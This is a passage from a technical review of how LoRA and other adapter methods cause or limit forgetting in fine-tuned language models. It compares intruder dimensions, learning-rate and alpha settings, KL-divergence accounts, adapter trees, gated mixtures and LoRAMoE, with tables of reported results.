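Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over too many directions for any one of them to cross the threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, the update covered roughly 385 directions, and the strongest new direction in a typical layer reached only 0.5% of the threshold.

### Less forgetting at the same accuracy

LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns the new task about as well. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The fully fine-tuned model scored 87.5%, and the LoRA versions scored between 86.8% and 87.4%. They measured forgetting by the loss on a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text, and full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA on all six tasks.

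LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning less closely on some tasks. On WinoGrande, for example, rank-64 LoRA scored 62.1% and full fine-tuning scored 65.8%. The researchers also used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning. A lower one might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting, as Liu and colleagues later found on mathematics.

The fully fine-tuned models forgot more even though they had almost no intruder dimensions among their strongest directions, so intruder dimensions can't be the only cause of forgetting.

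### How learning rate and alpha change the result

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at several learning rates. After five epochs the models had similar accuracy, but those trained at higher rates had more intruders and had forgotten more. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97, where 1 would mean that they always rise together, but only 0.59 in the Llama-2-7B models. The number of intruders had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on the new task in either case.

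Choosing a learning rate by its score on the new task can hide how much the model forgets. Li and colleagues compared six kinds of adapter, and their results mostly favoured LoRA. But in the mathematics test with the smallest adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, this method selected a high learning rate for LoRA, and LoRA caused the most forgetting of the six.

How much a lower learning rate helps depends on the model. Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters on mathematics at a rate of 0.0002, then again at 0.0001.

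| Model | Learning rate | Rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0002 | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.35 | 59.8% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 59.6% | 83.0% |

Before training, Mistral scored 62.6% on HellaSwag. Halving the rate recovered more than half of the loss without reducing mathematics performance. It also reduced the share of layers past the threshold from 91% to 27%. Qwen had few such layers to begin with, and the lower rate made little difference.

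The effect of α, the constant that sets the adapter's strength, is harder to isolate. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the common choice α = 2r with a fixed α of 8. Accuracy was about the same, but with α = 8 even high-rank adapters had intruder dimensions and forgot much more. This is surprising because LoRA multiplies its update by α/r. At rank 64, setting α to 8 cuts that multiplier from 2 to 0.125, which should make the adapter weaker.

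Learning rate may explain it. In the α = 2r runs, the researchers kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024. If they applied the same rule with α = 8, the rank-64 adapter trained at 16 times the learning rate it had with α = 2r, so both of its matrices could move much further from their starting values. The updates with α = 8 were also concentrated in fewer directions. At rank 768, their effective rank, which estimates the number of directions carrying the update, was below 50, compared with over 100 for α = 2r.

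When Xie and Alanwar lowered α on Mistral without raising the learning rate, the model forgot less. Perplexity rose by 1.77 instead of 4.71, and mathematics accuracy held up. They had calculated a separate limit for each layer, but using the same lower α for all layers worked about as well. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) likewise found that learning rate and α mattered more than the other settings it varied. Four of the five best runs on Qwen3-8B used α = 8 at rank 32, and four used a learning rate of 0.00005. General ability stayed close to that of the frozen model. A rule such as α = 2r is therefore of little use unless it also specifies a learning rate.

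### Do intruder dimensions cause forgetting?

A high learning rate could produce both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strongest intruder in each tuned matrix and left the rest of the update in place:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) σ u vᵀ

Here W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the adapter's update, and σ, u and v are the intruder's singular value and singular vectors. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder.

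For the rank-256 Llama-2-7B adapter trained on mathematics, shrinking the intruder dimensions to 30% of their strength reversed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. At rank 16, the same change reversed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. For the rank-256 code adapter, it reversed 12.8% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 4.3%. Shrinking them only to 70% reversed between 4% and 28% of the forgetting in the Llama-2-7B models and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7%.

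The intervention shows that intruders cause some of the forgetting, though most of the forgetting usually remained afterwards. As a comparison, the researchers shrank original directions of similar strength in RoBERTa, which made forgetting worse. This is a weak control, because shrinking what the model learned in pretraining would be expected to cause forgetting anyway.

Xie and Alanwar made a closer comparison by testing different parts of the same update. When they applied the rank-256 Mistral adapter at twice its normal strength only in the layers past the threshold, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340. When they applied it only in the other layers, scaled so that the total size of the change was the same, perplexity rose to 39. On Qwen and Llama, the damage differed between the two sets of layers by a factor of only about 1.5. The location of an update matters as well as its size, but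 the large gap comes from one fragile model at an exaggerated strength.

Other results suggest that learning normally introduces unfamiliar directions. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found that every method that fitted its training data well, including full fine-tuning, put most of its singular-value mass on directions poorly aligned with the original ones. Only methods that underfitted avoided this. Preserving the geometry of the weights also does not guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities. In Li and colleagues' tests of the largest adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, PiSSA disturbed the angles between the rows of the weight matrices less than LoRA did, but its loss on Wikipedia text rose more, by 0.065 compared with 0.049.

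### Adapters trained in sequence and merged

LoRA did worst when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the model's weights after each task and starting a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning scored about the same on the first task. After that, LoRA models of every rank lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, which built up in the merged weights.

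The researchers retrained the final classification layer for each task before testing, so an outdated classifier does not fully explain the decline. The adapters with the lowest ranks declined most, but rank was not the only difference. Because α times the learning rate was constant, the rank-1 adapter would have trained at 64 times the learning rate of the rank-64 adapter.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* found the opposite when BERT was fine-tuned on four tasks in sequence. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is low for LoRA, and the adapters covered only two of the attention matrices in each block. Shuttleworth and colleagues' recipe implies a learning rate 7.5 times higher at the same rank, and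 they adapted all the linear layers. The BERT adapters changed the model less and learned less. In the same study, other methods that froze nearly all the weights caused about as little forgetting as LoRA, so the low-rank structure may not be the reason LoRA reduced forgetting.

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, offers another reason why results differ between task sequences. Steele links forgetting to the angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces, and finds that rank affects forgetting only when those subspaces are similar.

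Merging adapters into the base weights can also make the original weights unrecoverable. After two merges, the stored matrix is W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, and the developer can recover W₀ only with a saved copy of it or of both updates.

Saving each adapter's update still doesn't make the tasks independent. Suppose an original weight is 5 and the first adapter raises it to 7. The second adapter starts from 7 and learns to subtract 1, which leaves 6. If the developer removes only the first adapter, the weight becomes 4. The second adapter learned its change for a model that included the first, so it may not work without it. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that their results favour keeping many separate adapters rather than combining them.

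### Forgetting as a shift in the model's outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from the model's behaviour on the new task. Their measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to possible answers:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the base model, π is the tuned model, and the sum covers all possible answers y to a prompt x. The researchers average the result over prompts from the new task. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. The divergence is 0 if the tuned model keeps these probabilities and 0.51 if it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, although this change makes it no more accurate. The measure needs no examples of the old tasks, so it is practical when a model has too many abilities to test.

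In one study, researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tools, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and then tested them on six general benchmarks. General scores barely changed as the models improved on the new task with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

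To find out why, the researchers built a small image-recognition network that they could train thousands of times. The new task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and any label that was correctly odd or even counted, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

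The researchers also tested this account by changing the training data. For each digit, they calculated the correct labels that would move the network's outputs least, then used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. When they instead used a reinforcement-trained model's outputs as training data, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from which answers the model learned.

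Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because it trains on the model's own attempts, which are already fairly likely under that model. In another comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions, the two that used the model's own answers changed its outputs less and caused less forgetting. Learning from wrong answers made no clear difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

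Later tests of KL divergence have given mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured it in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on new facts. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation was calculated from only six models.

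Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a reinforcement-trained model kept more of its old abilities than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. But they measured divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' prediction concerns divergence on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so the two methods had different starting points.

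### Where the two accounts disagree

Intruder dimensions and larger shifts in the model's outputs can both be correct explanations of forgetting in many cases. An intruder dimension changes the outputs, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism to explain why larger shifts damage old abilities. A high learning rate could increase forgetting through either or both.

If KL divergence determines forgetting, a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model with the same divergence from the base model on the new task should forget the same amount. If intruder dimensions do extra damage, the LoRA model should forget more. Shenfeld and colleagues' results can't show which is right, because their listed training settings include no adapters and every method they tested produced full-rank updates.

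Another way to separate the accounts would be to shrink the intruders after training and measure KL divergence on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues showed that shrinking them reduces forgetting, often with almost no change in accuracy, but did not measure this divergence. If it falls along with forgetting, the result fits both accounts. If it stays the same while forgetting falls, output shift on the new task can't fully explain the forgetting.

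Xie and Alanwar's threshold and Shenfeld and colleagues' account may differ most in what they predict for reinforcement learning with LoRA. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning concentrates a LoRA update in fewer directions at every learning rate, while supervised fine-tuning at moderate rates spreads it out. Xie and Alanwar's threshold implies that, of two updates of the same total size, the more concentrated one is more likely to create intruders, so reinforcement learning should do more damage. Shenfeld and colleagues' account predicts that it will do less damage if it keeps the outputs closer to those of the base model.

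## A tree of adapters for related websites

Separate adapters keep domains from overwriting one another, but an adapter for hotel reviews then learns nothing from restaurant reviews. If a single adapter is trained on every domain, conflicting domains all change the same weights. Chronopoulou and colleagues proposed a compromise in which similar websites share some adapters and all websites share one set. They did so partly in response to flat designs such as DEMix, which gives each domain its own feedforward expert.

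### How one batch passes through the tree

The smaller of the two trees covers four websites. Two publish scientific articles (frontiersin.org and journals.plos.org) and two carry reviews (booking.com and yelp.com). Each website is a leaf. The science sites share a parent node, the review sites share another, and the root sits above both parents. Each of the seven nodes has its own set of bottleneck adapters, one for each of the 12 blocks of a frozen GPT-2.

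When a batch of text from frontiersin.org arrives, GPT-2's first block turns it into vectors. Three adapters then process each vector h: the one for frontiersin.org, the one for science and the one at the root. The model averages their outputs. Each output includes h itself, so this amounts to keeping h and averaging the three adjustments:

h′ = h + ⅓ [a_leaf(h) + a_science(h) + a_root(h)]

If the three adapters adjust one number in the vector by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, that number rises by their average, 0.2. The result goes to the next block, whose adapters adjust it in the same way. Training then updates only the three sets of adapters on this path, so a batch from booking.com would update the booking.com leaf, the reviews parent and the root.

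The root therefore trains on every batch. Each website supplies a quarter of the batches, so each leaf receives about 5,500 updates, each parent 11,000 and the root 22,000. Adjustments that help with all four sites build up in the root, while one that helps with science but harms reviews mostly cancels out, because half the batches push the root towards it and the other half push it back. The parents and leaves can then learn the adjustments that help with only some of the sites.

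The training does not enforce this division, and Chronopoulou and colleagues do not report how the root performs alone. *TreeAdapter* (2026), which uses a tree of adapters to generate pictures of animal and plant species, enforces it by training the leaves first and then freezing them. Each ancestor then learns only what the adapters below it have not captured.

### Building a larger tree automatically

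A person can draw the tree by hand for four websites, but for 30, Chronopoulou and colleagues derived it from GPT-2's representations. They ran 1,000 sequences from each site through the model and compressed each resulting vector to 100 numbers. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the vectors as samples from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread. For any piece of text, the mixture model gives the probability that the text belongs to each cloud.

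They started with 30 clouds and assigned each website to the one that best matched its text. They then dropped the five clouds that had no websites, leaving 25. Some of these hold several sites. One includes the Baltimore Sun, the Chicago Tribune and city-data.com, a site about American cities.

The next step is to measure how far apart the clouds are, using KL divergence. For two clouds with centres μ₀ and μ₁ and covariance matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁ in N dimensions, it is

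KL(0‖1) = ½ [ tr(Σ₁⁻¹Σ₀) + (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₁⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀) − N + ln(det Σ₁ / det Σ₀) ]

The term with the centres grows as the clouds move apart, and the sum of the other terms grows as the clouds' shapes become more different. The divergence also depends on the order of the clouds. For example, in one dimension, two clouds with the same centre and variances of 1 and 4 have a divergence of 0.32 in one direction and 0.81 in the other. The researchers average the two directions, which gives 0.56 here.

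A clustering algorithm then joins the two closest clouds under a new parent node, and keeps joining the closest groups until only one is left. With 25 leaves, this takes 24 joins, so the tree has 49 nodes.

### How many adapters the tree needs

Chronopoulou and colleagues write that the added parameters grow with the logarithm of the number of domains, which can hold only for the adapters active at one time. Storage grows linearly, because a binary tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes and every node needs its own set of adapters. A tree with 4 leaves needs 7 sets, one with 25 needs 49, and one with 1,000 would need 1,999. This is almost twice as many as in a flat design with one set per leaf.

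The active path is much shorter. In a balanced tree with n leaves, it has about log₂ n + 1 nodes, which is 3 for four leaves and 11 for 1,000. But automatic clustering does not guarantee a balanced tree. With 25 leaves, the average path had eight nodes, compared with five or six in a balanced tree. In the worst case, every join adds a single leaf to one growing group, and path length also grows linearly with the number of leaves.

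In the larger tree, the adapters contain 58 million weights, and an average path uses 9.5 million of them. GPT-2 has 112 million. One path adds about 11% to the computation per token, and two paths add 22%.

### Results on familiar and unseen websites

Chronopoulou and colleagues mainly compared the tree with a single set of adapters trained on all the websites. They made these adapters wider so that they need as much computation as one path through the tree. In the four-site experiment, they also trained separate adapters for each site. The table shows average perplexity.

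| Model | 4 training sites | 7 held-out sites | 30 training sites | 38 held-out sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 26.8 |
| Separate adapters | 15.8 | 26.2 | not tested | not tested |
| One shared set | 15.9 | 24.8 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Tree, one path | 15.2 | 25.9 | 21.0 | 23.0 |
| Tree, two paths | not tested | 23.8 | not tested | 21.7 |

(The figures for the four training sites match an average of the losses, converted to perplexity afterwards. Averaging the perplexities directly gives slightly higher numbers but nearly the same gaps.)

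The tree had lower perplexity than the shared adapters on every website it trained on, four in the small experiment and 30 in the large one. The small experiment also shows why partial sharing might help, since sharing everything worked better than separate adapters for the two science sites but worse for the two review sites, and the tree did better than either on all four. The researchers equalised computation but not storage. The small tree has 33 million adapter weights and the shared set has 14 million, so some of the gain may come from extra capacity.

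On unseen websites, the tree did worse than the shared adapters when both used the same amount of computation. It did better only with two paths active, which doubles the adapters' computation.

The average perplexities on the seven held-out sites, 23.8 with the tree and 24.8 with the shared adapters, overstate the tree's advantage. For each site, the researchers tried both the science pair of paths and the reviews pair, and reported the better result. The tree's lead also comes entirely from TripAdvisor, where its perplexity was 26.0, against 34.1 for the shared adapters. Without that site, the averages are 23.5 for the tree and 23.2 for the shared adapters. The TripAdvisor result is odd because the booking.com path alone gave 37.0 and the yelp.com path alone gave 38.1, yet the two together gave 26.0. On the other six sites, adding a second path improved on the better single path by at most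 0.9.

The experiment with 38 held-out sites is better evidence because an automatic rule chose the paths. With two paths, the tree did better than the shared adapters on 22 sites, the same on 8 and worse on 8. Every result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

### What a wrong path costs

The gains on unseen sites depend on activating a suitable path. With either science path active, the model predicted TripAdvisor's travel reviews worse than unmodified GPT-2 did, with a perplexity of 47.9 compared with 41.3. GPT-2's own weights are frozen, so turning off the adapters restores the original model.

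No single path beat plain GPT-2 on average across the seven held-out sites either. The four paths had average perplexities between 29.5 and 34.4, compared with 29.2 for GPT-2.

A wrong choice may even do more harm with the tree than with separate adapters. On the biomedical site where the booking.com path raised perplexity to 34.8, a separate adapter trained only on booking.com gave 20.1, slightly better than plain GPT-2. Most of the held-out figures for separate adapters seem to come from losses rounded to one decimal place, which could put them off by about 5%, far too little to explain the gap. The gap may arise because the adapters on a path train together, so the root's adjustment may suit scientific text only when combined with those from the science nodes.

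Chronopoulou and colleagues measured only perplexity on web pages, nearly all from C4, a public collection of web text. They did not test general abilities such as answering questions or reasoning, and did not compare the tree with full fine-tuning. They suggest that training on any part of C4 helps with the rest because GPT-2's original training text differed somewhat from C4. Lower perplexity on unseen C4 websites is therefore weak evidence of what the adapted model may have lost elsewhere.

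### Choosing adapters for an unseen website

To choose paths for an unseen website, the researchers used the same Gaussian mixture they had used to build the tree. They ran 1,000 sequences from the new site through GPT-2, counted how many fell into each cloud, and chose the two paths corresponding to the clouds with the most sequences. For GitHub, these paths led to the technical publisher O'Reilly and to a help forum for SAP software.

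The second path sometimes lowers perplexity more than the first. For the film-industry site deadline.com, the first path led to LibraryThing, a site for cataloguing books, and gave a perplexity of 33.1, the same as plain GPT-2. Adding the second path, for the Daily Mail, lowered it to 26.8.

This method suits someone with a large amount of text from one source. A chatbot that receives a single short question has much less text to use when choosing a path through the tree, and the researchers left path selection for individual inputs to future work.

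In *AdapterSoup*, Chronopoulou, Peters and colleagues (2023) tried an approach that takes less compute and doesn't use a tree. They trained one adapter set for each of 21 websites, all from the same starting values. For a new site, they selected up to five related sets, again with a Gaussian mixture but this time using 100 sequences from the new site. They then averaged the weights of the selected sets into a single set, so the model runs no slower than with one adapter.

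On ten unseen websites, GPT-2 without adapters had an average perplexity of 27.6. Using the single adapter chosen by clustering lowered it to 24.0, averaging all 21 adapters to 24.3, and averaging only the related ones to 23.1. The earlier tree did better still, at 22.3, but it had trained on more websites and its adapters needed 16 times as much computation at inference. Because the adapters are small, that added only about 22% to GPT-2's own computation, compared with 1.4%.

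Averaging can also reduce the harm an adapter does outside its own domain. In the same 2023 study, Chronopoulou and colleagues trained several adapters on booking.com alone, with different learning rates and data orders. The best single adapter lowered perplexity on booking.com from 29.7 to 10.2, but raised it on yelp.com from 36.2 to 49.4, even though both sites consist of reviews. An average of three adapters trained at a learning rate of 0.001 scored 11.5 on booking.com and 42.5 on yelp.com, which kept most of the improvement on booking.com and removed about half of the increase on yelp.com. At higher learning rates, the averages did less harm elsewhere but improved much less on booking.com.

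A more recent flat design can add adapters as new material arrives. Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026), in *CaLLM*, store one average vector, called a prototype, for each adapter. They run a new batch through the frozen model with all adapters off, average the resulting vectors into e, and compute its distance from each prototype p:

d = 1 − (e · p) / (‖e‖ ‖p‖)

If the nearest prototype is close enough, the batch goes to that adapter. Otherwise the system creates a new adapter, or overwrites the least-used one if the pool is full. Because the system computes e without using the adapters, further training does not change how it represents a given text. Overwriting leaves the base model intact, but a rarely used domain can lose its adapter for good. Celik and colleagues argue that this seldom happens because similar tasks end up sharing an adapter.

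### Legal systems that share only the lower layers

The website tree places a full path of adapters in every block. Santosh and Elganayni (2025), in *ProMALex*, object that this gives the lower blocks too little shared capacity and the higher blocks too little specialised capacity. Their method, for court decisions from different legal systems, spreads the tree across the model's depth. In the lower blocks, all the systems share one LoRA adapter. In higher blocks, this adapter splits into separate ones, and the most similar systems split last.

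The illustration uses a model with 22 layers and five legal systems, labelled U to Y. All five share an adapter up to layer 7, after which U, V and W share one and X and Y share another. W splits off at layer 13, X and Y separate at layer 15, and U and V separate at layer 19. A document from U passes through one adapter in each layer. Each split divides the available rank in proportion to the amount of training text. The similarities between legal systems come from the frozen model's average representation of each system's documents.

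The researchers trained GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on English-language case law from the European Union, the European Court of Human Rights, India, the United Kingdom and Canada. They trained a second model on Swiss, German, Danish and Belgian cases. They gave every method a total rank of 64 per layer. They also rebuilt the website tree with LoRA adapters. The table shows average perplexity, and its last column shows results for the English-language models on legislation, which they had not been trained on.

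| Method | English-language cases | Multilingual cases | English-language legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.70 | 490.22 | 7.99 |
| One shared adapter | 8.03 | 7.10 | 5.19 |
| Separate adapters | 7.84 | 6.40 | 5.72 |
| Website tree with LoRA | 7.80 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| ProMALex | 7.50 | 5.47 | 4.97 |

On case law, the website tree again did better than the shared adapter and, by a small margin, the separate adapters. On legislation it did worse than the shared adapter, almost entirely because of India, where the tree's perplexity was 9.61 and the shared adapter's was 7.21. Specialising in the way a country's judges write evidently did not always help with its statutes. ProMALex had the best average in all three tests.

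Part of its advantage comes just from splitting by depth. Santosh and Elganayni got a perplexity of 7.69 on the English-language cases with evenly spaced splits, below the website tree's 7.80. Choosing the split points using similarities measured from the model's representations lowered it to 7.50.

This comparison is less favourable to the website tree than the original one. Chronopoulou and colleagues held active computation equal and let the tree store more weights, whereas here the total rank is fixed. A binary tree with five leaves has nine nodes, so dividing the rank of 64 evenly gives each node about 7, and one path uses far less than the shared adapter's 64. The researchers used the same low learning rate, 0.00002, for every method, and tuning it separately for each might change the gaps. ProMALex can only be used when a document's legal system is known, and the researchers did not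 test what happens to abilities outside law.

*HiLoRA* (2026), another hierarchy, has three fixed levels like the small website tree. It is designed for federated learning, in which many clients train a model together without pooling their data. Each client's weight update is the sum of three LoRA products: one shared by all clients, one shared by a cluster of similar clients and one of its own.

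### Grouping tasks by their gradients

*TreeLoRA* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups tasks into a tree by their gradients, because similar text does not always call for similar changes to a model. The model learns tasks one after another, and the tree helps it find an earlier task that resembles the new one.

Comparing the new task with every earlier task at every training step would be slow, so the method compares it with only one. It computes the gradient on the current batch twice, once with the adapter now in training and once with the stored adapter of an earlier task k, and records the difference. To decide which task to try next, it calculates a score for each:

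score = μₖ − 2 √(ln t / nₖ)

Here μₖ is the average difference so far, t is the number of steps, and nₖ is how often the method has tried task k. The method picks the task with the lowest score. Suppose that after 100 steps, task A has an average difference of 5.0 over 60 trials and task B has 5.5 over 10 trials. Their scores are 4.45 and 4.14, so the method tries B, which looks less similar but has had few trials. The tree speeds up the search by applying such scores to whole groups of tasks. A penalty in the loss then pushes the new adapter's gradient towards that of the chosen task.

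Unlike the website tree, this one is used only during training. After training, Qian and colleagues use the most recently trained adapter for every input, so there is no path to choose, but that adapter has to preserve everything the model learned before.

TreeLoRA was tested on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes Chinese opinion classification, code completion and mathematics. With the chat version of Llama-2-7B, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 3.46 percentage points using TreeLoRA, 18.50 using ordinary LoRA trained on one task after another, and 7.16 using O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles. TreeLoRA also trained in less than half the time of either.

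Most of the time saved, and perhaps some of the reduced forgetting, may come from a shorter training schedule. Over the eight tasks, TreeLoRA made 16 passes through the data and the other LoRA methods made 40. Qian and colleagues justify the difference by showing that O-LoRA's overall score on a smaller model drops from 33.73% to 30.60% on the short schedule, but they don't report forgetting for that run. The tree also made a modest contribution in their tests of individual components. On Mistral-7B, the overall score was 51.92% with neither the penalty nor the search, 54.03% with the penalty and a randomly chosen earlier task, and 54.77% with the full method. The 0.74-point gain from using the search instead of a random choice is smaller than the variation between runs.

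Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2026) later compared TreeLoRA with ordinary sequential LoRA on TRACE, using three models, and TreeLoRA had no clear advantage (*Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*).

| Model | Points forgotten, TreeLoRA | Points forgotten, sequential LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.50 | 7.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.69 | 9.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.52 | 12.32 |

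The two papers calculate the average slightly differently, but adjusting for this would raise the original 3.46 only to about 3.95. Siddika and colleagues were testing a rival method and used only two random seeds. Differences in training settings may explain much of the disagreement. Still, TreeLoRA's low forgetting evidently depends on conditions that the original paper does not isolate.

Siddika and colleagues' own method gives each task some weights of its own, which it later freezes, and lets tasks share others when their updates point in similar directions. Forgetting was between 1.3 and 2.2 points on the same three models. But when they removed the shared weights in a test on Qwen3-4B, the overall score rose from 49.16% to 51.70% and forgetting fell from 1.56 points to 0.85. That result comes from a single run. TRACE's tasks also have much less in common than two review websites do,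 and separate weights may be better for tasks this different.

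## Several adapters combined by a learned gate

A model with several adapters needs a way to choose between them. The website tree relied on a separate clustering step that needed many pieces of text from one source. A router, often called a gate in studies of adapters, can instead choose separately for each token, so the mix can change within a sentence.

### A gate between an adapter and the frozen layer

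*Mixture-of-Domain-Adapters* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a gate that weighs new knowledge against old. It adds a bottleneck adapter in parallel with the frozen feedforward layer in two blocks of RoBERTa-large, an encoder. The adapter and the frozen layer produce separate outputs.

At first only the adapter trains. It learns from domain text, such as 2,680 biology and chemistry papers, mixed with old pretraining text from Wikipedia and books. The loss is

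L = λ L_K + L_S, where L_S = (1/N) Σ ‖Fₗ − Kₗ‖²

L_K measures how badly the model predicts masked words in the domain text. L_S is computed on the old, general text and measures the difference between the frozen layer's output Fₗ and the adapter's output Kₗ in each of the N blocks that have an adapter. The adapter therefore learns to imitate the frozen layer on general text but can differ from it on domain text.

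The researchers then freeze the domain adapter and train the gate on labelled examples of a particular task, together with a small task adapter. From the output of the attention layer, the gate computes two weights between 0 and 1, and the block uses

o = w_K K + w_F F

Suppose that on a piece of general text the frozen layer outputs 8 and the adapter has learned to output 7.8. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 7.9, so a gate that doesn't distinguish between the domains does little harm. But the gate computes each weight separately, so the weights need not add up to 1, and weights of 0.9 and 0.8 would give 13.4.

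Diao and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets with only 16 labelled examples per class. It scored 52.2 on average, compared with 48.9 for full fine-tuning and 48.7 for the best ordinary adapter. On five of the datasets, the average fell from 65.8 to 60.6 when they removed the gate and to 58.3 when they removed the old pretraining text.

The gate worked less well with several domain adapters. On seven datasets, the average score was 56.9 with only the matching adapter, 55.0 with several in parallel and 54.4 with no domain adapter. On film reviews, adding the other adapters lowered the score from 58.1 to 47.9, which is worse than with no domain adapter. Diao and colleagues suggest that the gate sometimes selected the wrong adapter.

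These experiments provide little evidence about whether the model retains its general ability. For the general language tasks, the researchers used a domain adapter trained on text from those tasks. They did not test how other adapters, such as the biomedical one, affect general ability.

### How instruction data can erode factual recall

In *LoRAMoE*, Dou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to five million examples of seven kinds of task, including translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. Scores on most tasks rose and then levelled off, but the model got worse at answering factual questions from memory. In a larger run with ten million examples and more kinds of task, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 52.2% to 30.9%.

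The model might have kept the facts and only lost the habit of answering factual questions in the expected form. To check this, the researchers trained a model on three million instruction examples with no factual question sets, and then on factual questions alone, which should have restored a lost habit. They tested only on TriviaQA questions that did not overlap with the training data. The original model answered 33.5% correctly, a model trained only on factual questions answered 36.2%, and the model trained on the instruction examples first answered 13.7%.

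Dou and colleagues call the loss irreversible. They tried only one way of recovering the knowledge, so their result doesn't establish that, but it does rule out a simple change of answer format as the explanation.

### LoRAMoE and its balancing term

LoRAMoE freezes the base model and adds six LoRA experts of rank 4 to each matrix in the feedforward layers. The output of an adapted matrix is

o = W₀x + (α/r) Σ ωᵢ AᵢBᵢ x

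where the ωᵢ are the router's weights for the six experts. All six run on every token. Because the softmax weights sum to 1, the router cannot switch every expert off when the input has nothing to do with the new tasks.

Without further constraints, the router soon favours a few experts. These then train faster, which makes the router favour them even more. The usual balancing penalty would prevent this, but Dou and colleagues wanted a division of labour, with three experts for factual questions and three for everything else. Their balancing term is

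L_bal = σ²(Z) / μ(Z), where Zₙₘ = Iₙₘ Qₙₘ

Qₙₘ is the total weight that expert n receives over the tokens of training example m. Iₙₘ is 1 + δ if the expert's assigned type matches the example's type, and 1 − δ if it does not. The term is the variance of the values in Z divided by their mean. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus β times this term, and both β and δ are 0.1.

The term rewards even values in Z, so experts of the same type should receive equal weights. As printed, the formula also gives less weight to the experts whose type matches the example, although Dou and colleagues write that it gives them more. For a single token, the values in Z are equal when the three matching experts each have a weight of 0.150 and the other three each have 0.183, because 1.1 × 0.150 and 0.9 × 0.183 both come to 0.165. Swapping the two coefficients would produce the intended preference.

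In the trained model, the router did send factual questions mainly to the experts meant for them. The researchers' code may differ from the printed formula, or the ordinary loss may have produced this specialisation despite the term.

### What LoRAMoE preserved

The table shows accuracy after training on three million examples. "Filtered" tests leave out questions that overlap with the training data.

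| Test | Base model | Full fine-tuning | One LoRA adapter | LoRAMoE without the term | LoRAMoE with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.2 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 55.3 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA, filtered | 33.5 | 21.6 | 33.4 | 38.5 | 35.4 |
| Natural Questions | 18.5 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| Natural Questions, filtered | 7.8 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
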